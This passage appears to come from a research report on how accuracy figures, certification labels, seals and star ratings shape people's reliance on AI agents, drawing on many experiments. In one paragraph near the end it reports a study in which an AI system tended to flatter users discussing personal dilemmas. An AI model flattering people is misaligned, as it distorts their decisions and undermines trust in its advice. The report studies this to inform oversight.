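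People's expectations matter too. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 545 people and an AI advisor based on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw the AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers chose each participant's five transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of them. Half the participants learned how many the AI had gotten right, but not which ones. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's guess, as a share of all guesses.

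| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy not stated | Switched, accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

Participants who saw no accuracy figure expected the AI to be right about 60 percent of the time. Stating the figure reduced reliance on the two advisors that fell short of that expectation and made no significant difference for the one that met it. The same explanation would fit the speed-dating results if people there assumed that a model with no stated accuracy was right 60 or 70 percent of the time. It does not fit Lai and Tan's result, since few people can have expected the model to do worse than a coin toss.

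Simply stating an accuracy figure may therefore affect how much people rely on an agent, but the effect does not appear consistently. A published score may raise or lower reliance, depending on what buyers would have assumed without it. A manager who left a demonstration thinking that an agent almost never makes mistakes might check its work more after reading that it is 95 percent accurate.

### Percentages, frequencies and analogies

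Lai and Tan removed the effect of the 50 percent figure by explaining it. One group read that the model had an accuracy of about 50 percent, "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times." That group followed the model about 10 percent less than people who read the percentage alone, and did not differ significantly from people who saw no figure. This suggests that many participants had not worked out what 50 percent accuracy meant for the review in front of them.

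A vendor could easily make the same translation for an agent, saying that it gets about 20 refunds wrong in every 1,000 instead of that it is 98 percent accurate. A manager could then see roughly how many complaints to expect. However, Lai and Tan tried the frequency wording only with claims of 50 and 60 percent. They did not test whether it would also make people more cautious about a model with a high stated accuracy, where extra caution might be a mistake. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave both a frequency and a percentage, and their participants did respond to low figures, but the study had no group that saw only the percentage.

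He and colleagues tried to make an accuracy figure clearer by comparing it with something familiar. Some participants read that the loan system was 75 percent accurate, about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains. Those who knew more about the thing in the comparison said they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it any differently. The group given comparisons made worse decisions overall, getting 48 percent of the applications right, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the figure and 54 percent for people who saw neither.

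Analogies also bring in people's opinions of whatever the system is compared to. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and found the comparison ironic. But the choice of analogy seems to have mattered little in a second experiment, where 248 people worked with all three analogies in turn and relied on the system about as much with each, even though most knew little about French trains. A reader can understand an accuracy figure and still not know whether to prefer the system's judgment to her own, since that also depends on how good her own judgment is.

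### How much the size of the figure matters

In the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so any difference between groups came from the stated accuracy. People told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more often than people who were told 60 or 70 percent or given no figure. The difference was modest. According to He and colleagues' summary, participants' final answers matched the model's about 75 percent of the time with no figure and about 80 percent with one of the high figures.

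That measure includes many cases in which the participant agreed with the model from the start. A better test of the figure's influence is how often people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reported both measures for 1,224 people doing the same speed-dating task. For one set of predictions, stating an accuracy of 90 percent instead of 60 percent raised overall agreement by 2.9 percentage points and switching by 5.5 points, or only about one more switch in every 18 disagreements.

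Participants could reasonably have responded much more strongly to the stated accuracy. Before they saw the model's answers, they were right on only 53.6 percent of the first 20 predictions. Someone who knew that and believed the model was 90 percent accurate would have done best to follow it nearly every time. But most people do not know how accurate they are, and they can usually think of a reason for the answer they have already given.

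### After people learn how the model performed

A company that buys an agent can soon compare the vendor's figure with its own experience. Yin and colleagues imitated this by pausing after 20 of the 40 predictions to show each participant how often they and the model had been right. The model had been right 80 percent of the time in every group. In the second half, people who had read a high stated accuracy still followed the model more than those who had read a low one, but the difference was smaller. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer in the first half, and 1.4 percent in the second.

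Every group followed the model more in the second half, including people who had read that it was 95 percent accurate and had just learned that it was right only 80 percent of the time. They were apparently comparing the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model, so nearly everyone saw on the results screen that it had done better than they had. Yin and colleagues suggest that people try a task themselves before using a model for it. A company could have staff decide a sample of refunds without seeing the agent's decisions, then compare the two sets of results.

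Two more experiments, in which the model did much better or worse than expected, show that poor performance can weaken the effect of a high stated accuracy without eliminating it. In one, with 757 people, the model got either 55 or 100 percent of the first 20 predictions right. After a perfect score, people who had been told the model was 90 percent accurate still followed it more than people who had been told 60 percent. After a score of 55 percent, Yin and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. The other experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50 and 90 percent, and this wider gap still affected how much people followed the model after it had scored 55 percent.

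Rechkemmer and Yin compared the influence of three kinds of information in one experiment. Each of the eight groups saw a different combination of stated accuracy (60 or 90 percent), first-half result (55 or 95 percent), and confidence figures attached to the individual predictions (low or high). The table shows the effects on the second half of the task. Each number is the difference between two group averages, divided by the typical spread among individuals. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

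| Comparison | Belief that predictions are right | Agreement with the model | Switching to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| First-half result of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| High instead of low confidence | 0.56 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

The first-half result had about four times as much effect on switching as the stated accuracy, partly because the first-half results differed by 40 points and the stated accuracies by only 30. A high stated accuracy increased switching mainly when the first-half result was also high.

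Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people put too much weight on only 20 predictions. But if a model is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 11 or fewer out of 20 right in fewer than one run in 10,000. Participants who saw that result had excellent reason to think the 90 percent figure didn't apply to the predictions at hand. The worry is better founded for less extreme results, because the same model will get 16 or fewer right in about 13 percent of runs.

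A short run of good results is even weaker evidence. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of handling 20 jobs without an error, and at 98 percent accuracy the chance is 67 percent. A manager who has watched an agent process 20 refunds correctly can rule out a terrible agent, but she can't tell whether this one is right 95 percent of the time, 98 percent of the time, or nearly always.

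Participants in both speed-dating studies also learned the model's accuracy from a screen that gave the correct total, so they didn't have to find any errors themselves. Supervisors often lack this information, and may see no difference between a correct refund and a wrong one until a customer complains. A customer who received too much money probably won't complain.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned the right answers as they went along. Within a few rounds, they had adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice according to its accuracy. The researchers caution that such quick, clear feedback may be rare in practice, especially where over-reliance would do the most harm.

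### Confidence in individual predictions

A supervisor can't use a single accuracy figure to decide which jobs to check, but might be able to use a confidence figure for each job. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw a confidence figure with every prediction, ranging from 50 to 80 percent in the low-confidence groups and from 80 to 100 percent in the high-confidence groups. Before the halfway point, for the model that scored 55 percent, high confidence raised people's estimates of a prediction's chance of being right by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for a high stated accuracy. But high confidence had no reliable effect on whether people followed the predictions.

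Participants may have reported a belief they did not hold. They gave a number on the same scale as the model's confidence, right after seeing that confidence, so some may have started from the model's figure and adjusted it a little. This is a reason for researchers to record what people do as well as what they say they believe.

Confidence figures may still be useful for choosing what to check, despite this result. Rechkemmer and Yin compared a group that saw high figures throughout with a group that saw low ones throughout, whereas a supervisor would compare jobs, opening those with low figures and approving the rest. Rechkemmer and Yin note that an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues found that people followed a model more on predictions for which its confidence was higher.

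Following the more confident predictions helps only if the confidence figures are reliable. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with help from a language model, and some also saw estimates of its uncertainty. Those who saw no estimates were right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.7 percent for those who saw one estimate for the whole answer and about 65 percent for two groups that saw more detailed estimates. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the estimates were often overconfident, and that the questions were too hard for some participants even when they checked the answers carefully.

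General warnings don't seem to help people decide which answers to check either. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people considering language models as a source of health information, describing the risks lowered trust in the models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. This result is about confidence, not the quality of people's decisions, but it fits Guo and colleagues' finding that people can lose more by following an AI on the wrong occasions than by following it too often.

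### When more reliance was a mistake

Whether a figure that increases reliance does harm depends on how good the AI is and how good people are without it. The table compares the AI's performance with people's unaided performance in three of the experiments, and includes two of the advisors that Bhattacharya and colleagues tested.

| Experiment | People alone | AI | Effect of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
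| Lai and Tan, stated accuracy of 87% | 51% | 87% | More reliance and better decisions |
| He and colleagues, stated accuracy of 75% | 43% in a pilot study | 70% | No clear change, and people still relied too little |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, stated accuracy of 20% | 28% | 20% | Less reliance, and no loss from using the AI |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, stated accuracy of 60% | 37% | 60% | No clear change, and large gains with or without the figure |

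The extra reliance in Lai and Tan's experiment clearly helped. Participants who knew the model's accuracy were right nearly 13 percentage points more often than those who saw only its predictions, and they would have gained another 12 points by following it every time. Stating the accuracy may also have helped them decide when to follow the model. This group followed correct predictions significantly more often than incorrect ones, which was true in only one of the other four versions that Lai and Tan compared. Even the false claim of 50 percent accuracy led to better decisions than no figure did, but only because the model was much more accurate than claimed.

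The loan experiment is an example of under-reliance. Participants were right on 52 percent of the applications, while the system was right on seven out of ten. He and colleagues think that participants overestimated their own skill. About half of their mistakes came from rejecting correct advice and half from accepting incorrect advice, so many people relied on the system too little overall and still followed it when it was wrong.

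Bhattacharya and colleagues provide the best evidence that an honest figure can reduce over-reliance, but it is weaker than it looks. People who didn't know that their advisor was right only 20 percent of the time ended up 5 percentage points less accurate than their own first guesses. Those who knew lost no accuracy. However, both groups ended up about equally accurate, at 26 and 25 percent. The group without the figure had happened to make better first guesses, so it had more accuracy to lose by switching to the advisor's answers.

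Even when given the accuracy figure, participants switched to the worst advisor's answer on 14 percent of their guesses. If an advisor picks the right contestant one time in five, each of the other two has, on average, a 40 percent chance of being the right one. So unless participants could spot the advisor's one correct answer, they would have done better to pick someone else.

The speed-dating studies give the clearest warning about vendors' scores. Some participants read that the model was 90 percent accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and others read 60 percent. Before learning that it was right on only 55 percent of the first 20 cases they saw, the first group followed it more than the second. A manager could likewise rely too much on a vendor's score if the vendor tested its agent mostly on simple refunds and her company handled mostly complicated ones. The participants lost little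 accuracy by following the model because they were barely better than chance themselves. Experienced staff who get 95 percent of refunds right would lose far more by deferring to an agent that gets 55 percent right.

### From online participants to companies

The participants in the experiments were crowdworkers, and most had never done the tasks before. Experienced staff may rely less on a stated figure because they can compare the agent's judgment with their own. Having that judgment also gives them more to lose if they rely on a figure that is wrong. Managers who buy an agent because they lack experienced staff are more like the participants.

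The stakes were also small. Yin and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, on top of a flat $1.50, and this had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), most of the AI's advice was wrong, and people who earned small rewards for accuracy asked for less advice and gave more correct answers. They were still much less willing to withhold an answer than people without access to the AI. Larger stakes might make a company more careful, but the employee who reads the score may not be the one who bears the consequences of an error.

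Following the model and rejecting it also took about equal effort, since participants had to choose an answer either way. A supervisor can often let an agent proceed by doing nothing, while checking it means opening the order and reading the customer's messages. A figure that gives her an excuse to skip this work may have more influence than it did in the experiments. (Operators who monitor automated systems for long periods are a closer comparison, and a later section covers them.)

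The stated accuracy figures were lower than those a buyer of an agent is likely to see. No participant had to choose between systems with stated accuracies of 98 and 99.5 percent, although the first makes four times as many errors. Newer research hasn't filled this gap. According to the literature review in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), studies of reliance on language models have examined the effects of explanations, expressed uncertainty, individual differences and context.

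Finally, participants decided about one prediction at a time, whereas a manager may set a single rule for thousands of jobs, so a small change in belief can cause a large change in reliance. Suppose each error costs $100, a check costs $3, and checks catch every error. Checking every job is then worthwhile if the agent gets more than 3 percent of jobs wrong. A manager who believes the agent is right 96 percent of the time will have every job checked. If a score raises her estimate to 98 percent, she will have none checked. That 2-point change is smaller than the 2.7-point change in belief that a higher stated accuracy produced in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment. If the agent is actually right 94 percent of the time, her company will lose $6 per job to errors instead of paying $3 for a check, or an extra $30,000 over 10,000 jobs.

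## How people read certificates and seals

A certificate gives its reader no number. A manager who reads that an agent is 98 percent accurate at least knows what kind of claim the vendor is making. If she sees a certificate instead, she has to guess what the auditor examined and how well the agent had to do to pass. If she guesses too generously, she will trust the agent with work that nobody tested it on.

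### What readers think a seal covers

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal displayed by online shops. The seal was meant to assure shoppers about a shop's business and security practices, but it also raised their expectations of the products. Houston and Taylor called this the expectation gap. The paper also cites 2012 research by Kirlappos and colleagues as evidence that people often misread web seals and relied on them too much.

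A seal like WebTrust can be entirely accurate and still mislead people. A shop may protect its customers' card numbers and sell them shoes that fall apart. In the same way, an agent might have strict limits on which customer records it can read and still miscalculate refunds. (Whether certified sellers are in fact safer is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

People could make the same mistake with AI labels. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 laypeople about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate for digital services with 35 criteria under four headings. Eleven of them indicated that the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind. Nine indicated the same for data protection and eight for reliability, but only two did for "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users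 and a ban on setting prices based on their personal data.

Readers can misunderstand even a familiar word such as "reliability." One of the label's reliability criteria requires the provider to safeguard the continuity of the service. An agent that is always available could satisfy this criterion while sending one refund in ten to the wrong customer. Some interviewees noticed that the label did not cover accuracy. One wanted a criterion showing that an AI had been right 99 percent of the time rather than 80, and some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust." In an accompanying survey of 302 people, only 55 percent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

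Adding detail to a label doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked 232 people to imagine applying for a job at a company that uses an AI system to evaluate applications. One group saw no label, another saw a simple badge for trustworthy AI, and a third saw a badge that also listed seven requirements drawn up by an expert group for the European Commission. People who saw the list rated the system's competence 0.55 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw the simple badge.

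The list named good qualities without stating how well the system had done on any of them, so it gave readers more reasons for confidence and none for doubt. A list of what the auditors had not examined might have lowered readers' confidence, or it might have had no effect because many people wouldn't read it. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees dismissed the Swiss label's criteria as "all blah blah blah" and admitted that they often skip such messages.

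### Experiments in which labels raised trust

In all three of their experiments, de Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an AI system more, and were more willing to use it, when it had a label, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the second experiment, with 232 mostly young and well-educated people, the label with the list raised ratings of the system's competence by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. The same label raised them by only 0.8 points in the third experiment, whose 846 participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

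These participants also knew little about the system beyond its label. They read that a panel of experts had verified that it met criteria for trustworthy AI, then rated how much they trusted it. Without other information, they had good reason to rate it higher. The manager buying a refund agent has other information, so a badge would probably affect her trust less.

Scharowski and colleagues found smaller effects in their survey. Participants chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the Swiss label, and then rated both systems again, assuming they had received it. Trust rose by 9.1 points for the high-stakes systems and 6.6 points for the low-stakes ones.

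Some of that increase may have come from the survey's design. Between the two sets of ratings, participants answered whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71 percent said it would. Those participants may then have felt they should raise their ratings. No group rated the systems twice without a label, so it is unclear from this survey how much ratings would have changed anyway.

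These studies compared systems that had a label with systems that didn't. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested labels with three levels, drawn like a traffic light. A hundred people saw pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green label, or no label. Trust, acceptance and willingness to use the products all rose from red to yellow to green, and people were willing to pay more for products with better labels. Advertising slogans shown with some of the products had no effect on trust.

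The red labels matter most for the question of over-reliance, because they lowered trust. A scheme that only awards certificates can't lower trust directly, since a vendor that fails has nothing to display. But Pfeuffer's experiment could not show whether participants' trust was at the right level, because the products did not exist and the labels were assigned at random. Participants knew that green meant a product met the seven European criteria to a high degree. They adjusted their trust without knowing how high that degree was or how the seven criteria were combined into one color.

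### What happens to systems without a label

Products without a label got about the same ratings as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer found the same pattern in an earlier study of labels for data security and privacy. People apparently assume that a product they know nothing about is average. A bad product would then do better with no label than with a red one.

De Almeida and colleagues found that a missing label can also count against a system. In their third experiment, each participant rated two AI systems. Half saw a label on the first system only, and the rest saw no label on either. The table shows the systems' average competence ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

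| Group | First system | Second system, never labeled |
|---|---|---|
| First system had a label | 5.06 | 3.92 |
| First system had no label | 4.27 | 4.21 |

The label on the first system lowered people's ratings of the second, unlabeled system by about 0.3 points, and their willingness to use it by about the same amount. The group that saw a label on one system rated the two 1.1 points apart, although the ratings were nearly equal without labels. Similarly, a buyer comparing vendors may exaggerate the difference between a certified agent and an uncertified one, and turn down a good agent because its vendor never applied for a certificate.

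The two studies probably disagree about missing labels because De Almeida and colleagues told participants that an unlabeled system "has not received a certification label," while Pfeuffer simply showed the product without one. A missing certificate is easy to overlook on a vendor's website, but buyers will notice that it's missing if their company's purchasing form asks whether the agent has one.

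### Experiments in which seals made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals did not generally change how much people trusted an AI system, but trust did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense because a seal from an institution people distrust gives them little reason to trust the system. The increase may also partly reflect personality, since people who trust institutions may be more willing to trust AI systems too.

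Participants in the same study most wanted seals for verification, but they also understood those seals least. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs tried. For example, a proof could establish that an investment program never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who has asked to avoid risk, but not that the investments will make money.

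Tausch and colleagues tested both certification and verification with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to a bank's financial advisor, while the rest would stay in an account and lose value to inflation. One group had an AI advisor with no information about its quality. A second group's AI had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection organization known for checking cars, and a third group's had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human advisor.

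| Advisor | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the three AI advisors. Tausch and colleagues still see the higher median investment for the verified advisor as a hint that verification may affect behavior without affecting the trust people report. Average investment gives little support to that idea, since it differed by only about €4,000 between the verified advisor and the one with no assurance, and individual investments varied very widely.

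That variation also means the experiment can't rule out a useful or harmful effect. A rough calculation from the spread of the amounts suggests that the TÜV certificate could lead people to hand over anywhere from about €5,000 less to €10,000 more. An extra tenth of each person's inheritance would matter to a bank and its customers, and this study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

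Participants who read about the certificate also read that it did not ensure that the advisor functioned correctly. Few vendors put such a disclaimer beside their badge, although AIUC makes a similar point in its submission to regulators. The disclaimer may have canceled an effect of the certificate. If so, plainly stating what a certificate does not cover is an easy way to prevent over-reliance. Tausch and colleagues had no group that saw the certificate without the disclaimer, so this is a guess.

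One measure did change. People felt they had a clearer idea of how the advisor worked, and what it could and couldn't do, when it was verified than when they had no information about its quality. But they had learned very little about how it chose investments. A manager who felt the same way might see less need to ask the vendor further questions.

### Before and after using a certified system

The studies so far recorded what people thought of systems they had never used. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes a 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and other researchers in which 644 people identified bacterial infestation with advice from an AI system. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. Participants reported their trust and vigilance before and after the task.

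Before use, people rated their trust in certified systems at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 for uncertified ones. They rated their vigilance, meaning their readiness to look for the system's errors, at 3.67 for certified systems and 3.87 for uncertified ones. OwnYourAI describes these differences as a 10.65 percent rise in trust and a 5.2 percent fall in vigilance. A 5 percent lower rating of one's own vigilance doesn't mean 5 percent fewer checks. But both differences are in the direction that critics of trust scores would expect, and they appeared before anyone knew whether the system deserved the extra trust.

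After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The strongest influence on both was now how reliably the system had performed. Similarly, in the speed-dating experiments, a model's results on the first 20 predictions mattered more than its stated accuracy. At the end of their study, Tausch and colleagues told people that five years had passed and that their advisor had either gained 10 percent a year or lost 3 percent. This news also had a very large effect on trust, even though they explained that the market was partly responsible.

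A certificate could still do some harm after people use a system, by making them more disappointed if it performs poorly. Suppose people expect a certified system to be right 95 percent of the time and an uncertified one 85 percent, but both are right 75 percent of the time. The certified system falls 20 points short of expectations and the uncertified one only 10. According to OwnYourAI, people were more disappointed by an unreliable system when it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust. They did not necessarily trust the certified system less overall, because the certificate had also raised their initial trust.

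Tausch and colleagues expected a similar backlash after a failed investment but found no clear sign of one. Their certificate had not raised trust, so there was less trust to lose. In a company, such a backlash might help by making staff take a failing agent's errors seriously, but it might also lead them to give up on an agent that was still good at most of its work.

#### Did the certificate improve reliance?

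In the most surprising result, OwnYourAI reports that certification helped people rely on the AI more appropriately, particularly when the system was unreliable. But its measure, relative AI reliance, is how often people followed the AI's advice when the advice was correct. Someone who accepted every recommendation without thinking would get a perfect score, so the result is not strong evidence against the worry that certificates cause over-reliance.

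Suppose a person and the AI disagree on 30 cases, and the AI is right on 20 of them. Without a certificate, the person follows the AI on 8 of those 20 cases and on 3 of the 10 where it is wrong.

| | Correct advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Right answers (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Certificate, better judgment | 12 | 3 | 19 |
| Certificate, more reliance on everything | 12 | 8 | 14 |

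Relative AI reliance rises from 40 to 60 percent in both of the last two rows, although the person does better in one and slightly worse in the other. The result therefore shows only that the certificate made people reject good advice less often. To tell whether it improved their decisions overall, one would also need to know how often they followed bad advice.

The reduction in that mistake is still useful, and there is a plausible reason it was larger for the unreliable system. People who have seen an AI make several errors may start to reject nearly everything it recommends, and a certificate could give them a reason to keep considering its advice. A supervisor who has found three bad refunds in a morning might want to redo all of the agent's work by hand. With a certificate, she might keep approving the simple claims, though whether that is wise depends on how unreliable the agent is.

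#### When experience comes too late

The early drop in vigilance that a certificate causes matters more than its size suggests, because a supervisor often has to find an agent's errors herself. If she checks less, she may miss the errors that would teach her to rely on the certificate less, and her over-reliance may last.

Suppose a refund agent gets 6 percent of its jobs wrong and handles 500 in its first week. A supervisor who opens 100 of them at random will find about six errors and has almost no chance of finding none. If she opens only 25 because the agent has a certificate, she will find one or two on average and has a 21 percent chance of finding none. She may then conclude that the certificate was right and check even less the next week. Nobody has shown that a certificate cuts checking this much. But if people check less of an agent's work because of a certificate, they will also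 take longer to discover that they shouldn't have trusted the certificate.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between what people say and what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that tended to flatter them, and some saw a warning about this. The more explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their view of its objectivity, but had limited effect on how far they took its advice. The study tested warnings, not certificates, but a certificate might likewise improve people's opinion of an agent without changing what they let it do.

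Tausch and colleagues' data suggest how that could happen. Trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested with the AI advisors. On average, people invested roughly €17,000 more for each extra point of trust. If a certificate raised trust by a third of a point, as in the experiment on bacterial infestation, it would probably add less than €6,000. Groups of about 130 people would usually be too small to detect that effect.

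What people read about the certificate probably matters too, since the distinction between words and actions can't explain why two of the studies found no general effect even on what people said. Trust rose among De Almeida and colleagues' participants, who read that experts had confirmed that the system met criteria for trustworthiness. It did not rise among Tausch and colleagues' participants, who read that the certificate did not ensure correct functioning.

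The issuer matters less consistently than one might expect. TÜV is one of the most familiar certifiers in Germany, but its certificate had no clear effect on trust. De Almeida and colleagues attributed their labels to an unnamed foundation that specializes in assessing AI, and those labels had the largest effects of all. Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust in the issuer mattered, so an unknown issuer may do well only if people assume it is competent and independent.

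#### The trust tipping point

Another explanation is that seals work only on people who aren't yet convinced. Adam and colleagues proposed this in 2020 after studying seals on websites that varied in how trustworthy they appeared. As Tausch and colleagues summarize it, a seal raises trust in a website only if the site's trustworthiness is below a certain level, which Adam and colleagues call the trust tipping point. Wischnewski and colleagues used this idea to explain why their seals had no general effect.

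The evidence from AI labels only partly fits the idea of a tipping point. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, the label raised trust more for high-stakes systems, where average trust began at 49 out of 100, than for low-stakes ones, where it began at 67. But people who began near 100 had little room to move up, which would produce the same pattern without a tipping point. De Almeida and colleagues also found less trust in the competence of high-stakes systems, but their label had about the same effect on both kinds. Tausch and colleagues' participants were only moderately trusting at the start, so a certificate should have had plenty of room to raise their trust.

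If there is a tipping point, a badge would do little for a famous vendor and a lot for an unknown one. The danger of over-reliance would then depend on why the vendor seemed untrustworthy. If the vendor was merely unknown and its agent is good, the badge helps buyers judge it fairly. If buyers were wary because the demonstration went badly or the documentation was thin, the badge would raise trust where their doubts were most justified. An experiment could separate the two cases by varying both how good an agent looks and how good it is. The AI experiments described here varied at most one of these along with the label.

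#### Familiarity

People may also respond more strongly to AI certificates as they get used to them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that researchers who first found that seals had no effect on trust in online shopping reported years later that seals were highly effective. Tausch and colleagues suggest that the first result, published in 2008, arose because participants may not have understood or recognized the seal. AIUC-1 has existed only since 2025, so most managers probably haven't seen it often enough to have strong feelings about it. A weak effect today would therefore be poor evidence that such certificates will remain harmless or useless.

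### Experts and lay readers

The people in these experiments were mostly consumers or job applicants, and none was buying an AI agent for a company. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers might make better use of certificates because they have the expertise and a reason to find out what a certificate means. But the people in a company who have that expertise may not be the ones who decide how much to check.

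OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarizes a 2026 study in which Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users viewed certification more positively and treated a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system. The experts were more skeptical and wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. Thirty interviews give little evidence of how common each view is, but the findings are consistent with the risk that certificates most influence the people least able to question them.

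People can be skeptical of certificates and still respond to them. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people who thought they knew a lot about AI trusted products with a green label more, and products with a red label less, than people who thought they knew little. The participants had no way to check what a label was based on, but a specialist at a company can ask for the audit report.

Experts and lay users also disagreed about how often a certified system should be rechecked. Lay users preferred an annual check, while experts wanted one whenever the system was updated. The experts' preference suits agents much better because vendors update them often. A manager who treats an agent's certificate like a car's yearly inspection will trust it for too long.

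Both groups preferred independent organizations or government agencies as certifiers. They were not keen on private companies, and the experts mentioned conflicts of interest. That could count against AIUC, although as an insurer it also stands to lose money when an agent it covers goes wrong.

For systems that support human decisions, such as medical diagnoses, experts wanted certifiers to test how well the person and the AI perform together. Auditors who test a refund agent alone can measure how often it makes mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes a supervisor will catch. If the agent's certificate makes her less vigilant, more bad refunds could reach customers even though the agent performs exactly as it did in the audit.

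## How buyers use star ratings and grades

A manager buying an agent usually has more information than a certificate, such as a trial, an audit report or a breakdown of the score, but she may ignore all of it once she has seen the summary. Economists have studied the same situation in the markets for mutual funds, refrigerators and nursing homes, where people can see both a simple rating and fuller information. From records of people's choices, economists can get some idea of which they used.

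### Stars for mutual funds

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and invests it for them. Morningstar, a financial research company, rates funds from one to five stars based on their past returns, adjusted mildly for how much those returns fluctuated. Investors can also look at the returns directly.

*What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (Ben-David, Li and colleagues, 2019) tracked the money going into and out of 3,432 US stock funds. Between 1997 and 2011, investors put $656 billion more into five-star funds than they took out. An equal number of funds with the best past performance attracted a net $274 billion to $326 billion, depending on whether and how the ranking adjusted for risk. Star ratings explained more of these flows than returns did, even when the analysis included ten years of monthly returns.

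These totals don't prove that investors neglected better information. The stars summarize returns, and some of the money may have followed the advertisements in which fund companies display them.

A change in Morningstar's method provides a better test. Until June 2002, Morningstar ranked all US stock funds together, so a mediocre manager who invested in small companies could get five stars just because small companies had done well. Morningstar then began ranking each fund only against others that invested in companies of similar size and type. That month, 54 percent of funds changed rating, compared with 11 percent in a normal month.

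Investors relied on the stars about as much before the rating method changed in June 2002 as they did afterwards, although those who understood the stars and wanted to find skilled managers should have relied on them less before then. After allowing for returns and category, stars explained 4.2 percent of the variation in flows before the change and 4.5 percent afterwards. Investors could have made the correction themselves, because the categories already existed. But in the three months before the change, flows tracked funds' existing stars more closely than the ones they were about to get under the fairer method.

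A company could make the same mistake with a benchmark that ranks all agents together. An agent that answers questions about delivery dates might get a better grade than one that settles disputed refunds, only because its job is easier.

In the published version of the paper, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) put more emphasis on simple performance chasing, which they found best explains where investors put their money. Both versions support the view that investors rely on simple signals. The flows alone don't show whether investors lost money by relying on these signals, or how much.

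### Globes for sustainability

In March 2016 Morningstar began rating funds on sustainability as well, giving more than 20,000 of them one to five globes. Another company, Sustainalytics, had already scored businesses on their environmental, social and governance records. Morningstar averaged the scores of the businesses in each fund and ranked the fund within its category. The top 10 percent got five globes and the bottom 10 percent got one. Each fund's web page showed the globes in a large picture, with the average score and exact percentile rank beside it in smaller type.

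Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, treated the launch as a natural experiment. The funds hadn't changed, and a determined investor could already have looked up the underlying scores. Before the launch, money had flowed at similar rates into the funds that would later get one globe and those that would get five. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that over the next 11 months, the ratings took $12 billion to $15 billion from one-globe funds and brought $24 billion to $32 billion to five-globe funds. The difference in flows between the two groups was about 0.7 percent of a fund's assets each month.

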